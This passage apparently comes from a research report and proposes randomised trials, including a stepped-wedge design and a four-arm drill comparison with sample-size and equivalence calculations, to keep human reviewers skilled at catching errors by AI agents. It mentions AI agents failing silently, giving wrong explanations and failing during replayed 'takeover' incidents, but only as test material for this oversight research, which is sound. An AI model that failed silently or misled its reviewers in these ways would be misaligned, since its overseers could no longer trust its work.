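Gan and Gan propose testing the mechanism with a stepped-wedge study, in which every team eventually gets the automated checker, but in random order. At any given time, some teams would have used it for longer than others. Researchers would test everyone's unaided skill beforehand and again at intervals, and record how much practice and training people get.

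This would avoid the main weakness of the Polish colonoscopy study, which relied on a before-and-after comparison. Researchers would still have to adjust for calendar time, because more teams would have the checker towards the end.

The proposal also includes randomly giving some teams extra training, to test whether this makes up for the lost practice. If unaided skill stayed stable while practice declined, the assumed effect of lost practice on skill would be weak for that task. If training maintained skill cheaply, an organisation could rely on the checker without losing its reserve of human skill. The study would also test whether people and the checker make the same mistakes. If they do, it would be wrong to add up their evidence as though it were independent.

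### A trial of generated drills

The stepped-wedge study could show whether training in general preserves skill, but deciding whether to use generated drills requires comparing them with the alternatives. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Trattner (2026) proposes randomly assigning people to different kinds of fact-checking practice and testing them later, without AI, on claims they have not seen. The trial below adapts this plan to people who review AI agents' work. The adapted design is untested, and its numbers are starting points.

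For six months, participants spend an hour every two weeks on one of four activities.

| Group | Activity |
|---|---|
| Generated drills | New failures written by software and checked by an expert, with feedback |
| Ordinary refreshers | The employer's usual course and human-written exercises, with feedback |
| Unaided work | Real reviews with the AI switched off, which a colleague later checks |
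| No added training | Normal work with the AI |

The unaided-work group matters because occasionally switching the AI off may work just as well. In the logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, people's later skill was more closely related to how much they had kept reasoning on their own while AI was available than to how often they had asked it for help.

Comparing drills only with no added training would not show whether people improved because of the drills or simply because they practiced more. In Trattner's hypothetical example, people score 70 percent after practice with AI, 70 percent after practice without it, and 60 percent after no extra practice. Practice with AI raises scores by ten points over no extra practice, but so does practice without AI.

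The main test takes place three months after the last session, to measure what people have retained. Without AI help, each participant judges 40 real incidents in which the AI made a mistake and 80 similar cases in which it did not. At five minutes a case, this takes ten hours, which could be spread over several weeks. Neither the drill generator nor the trainers may have access to the incidents beforehand, as in a test of the generator's coverage. Experts confirm the correct answers without knowing which participants are in which group.

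Before seeing any results, another set of reviewers decides which incidents are of a kind that appeared in the drills. The researchers can then measure coverage and score drilled and undrilled kinds separately. If the generated-drill group does better than the others on drilled kinds but worse than the untrained group on the rest, the drills have taught a harmful habit.

Each participant should also handle two or three replayed incidents from beginning to end, in which the AI fails during what seems to be ordinary work. The researchers would score each stage of the takeover separately. Three incidents are too few to grade an individual, but a group of 60 people would provide 180 attempts.

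The number of participants needed depends on how much their true *d*′ varies. If its standard deviation is 0.5, about 60 people per group would give the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 between two groups. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, that difference would mean catching 62 percent of errors instead of 50. To allow for a fifth of participants dropping out, the researchers should recruit 75 per group, or 300 in total. They should compare everyone by assigned group, because people who struggle with the drills may be the most likely to leave. Colleagues in different groups might share drills. Assigning whole teams to the same group would prevent this but require more people.

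Showing that generated drills are as good as ordinary refreshers would take a much larger trial. As Trattner points out, the lack of a significant difference is not evidence that two methods are equivalent. If differences below 0.15 are too small to matter, the whole 90 percent confidence interval would have to lie between −0.15 and 0.15 before the researchers could claim equivalence. With 60 people per group, the interval would extend about 0.18 either side of the estimate, which is too wide to fit. Even if the two methods were equally good, the trial would need about 260 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence. Testing for equivalence matters because the most realistic advantage of generated drills may be that they are cheaper, not that they teach more.

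If the test has too few incidents, its results might apply only to those incidents, however many people take part. A bank of 200 incidents, from which each participant gets a different 40, would make this much less likely. Yan and colleagues' test data contained 52 labelled incidents in 78 coding sessions. At that rate, experts would have to examine about 300 sessions to find 200 incidents, and more if they left out trivial ones.

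The trial could also help improve the generator. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) is named after a design that randomises each person repeatedly instead of once. In the generated-drill group, software could randomly choose whether each session contains a silent failure, a false alarm or a wrong explanation. Researchers could then see which kind of drill is followed by the most improvement in the next session.

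The companies taking part should collect the test incidents during the training, so that the incidents are new to the generator and come from the AI that participants currently supervise.
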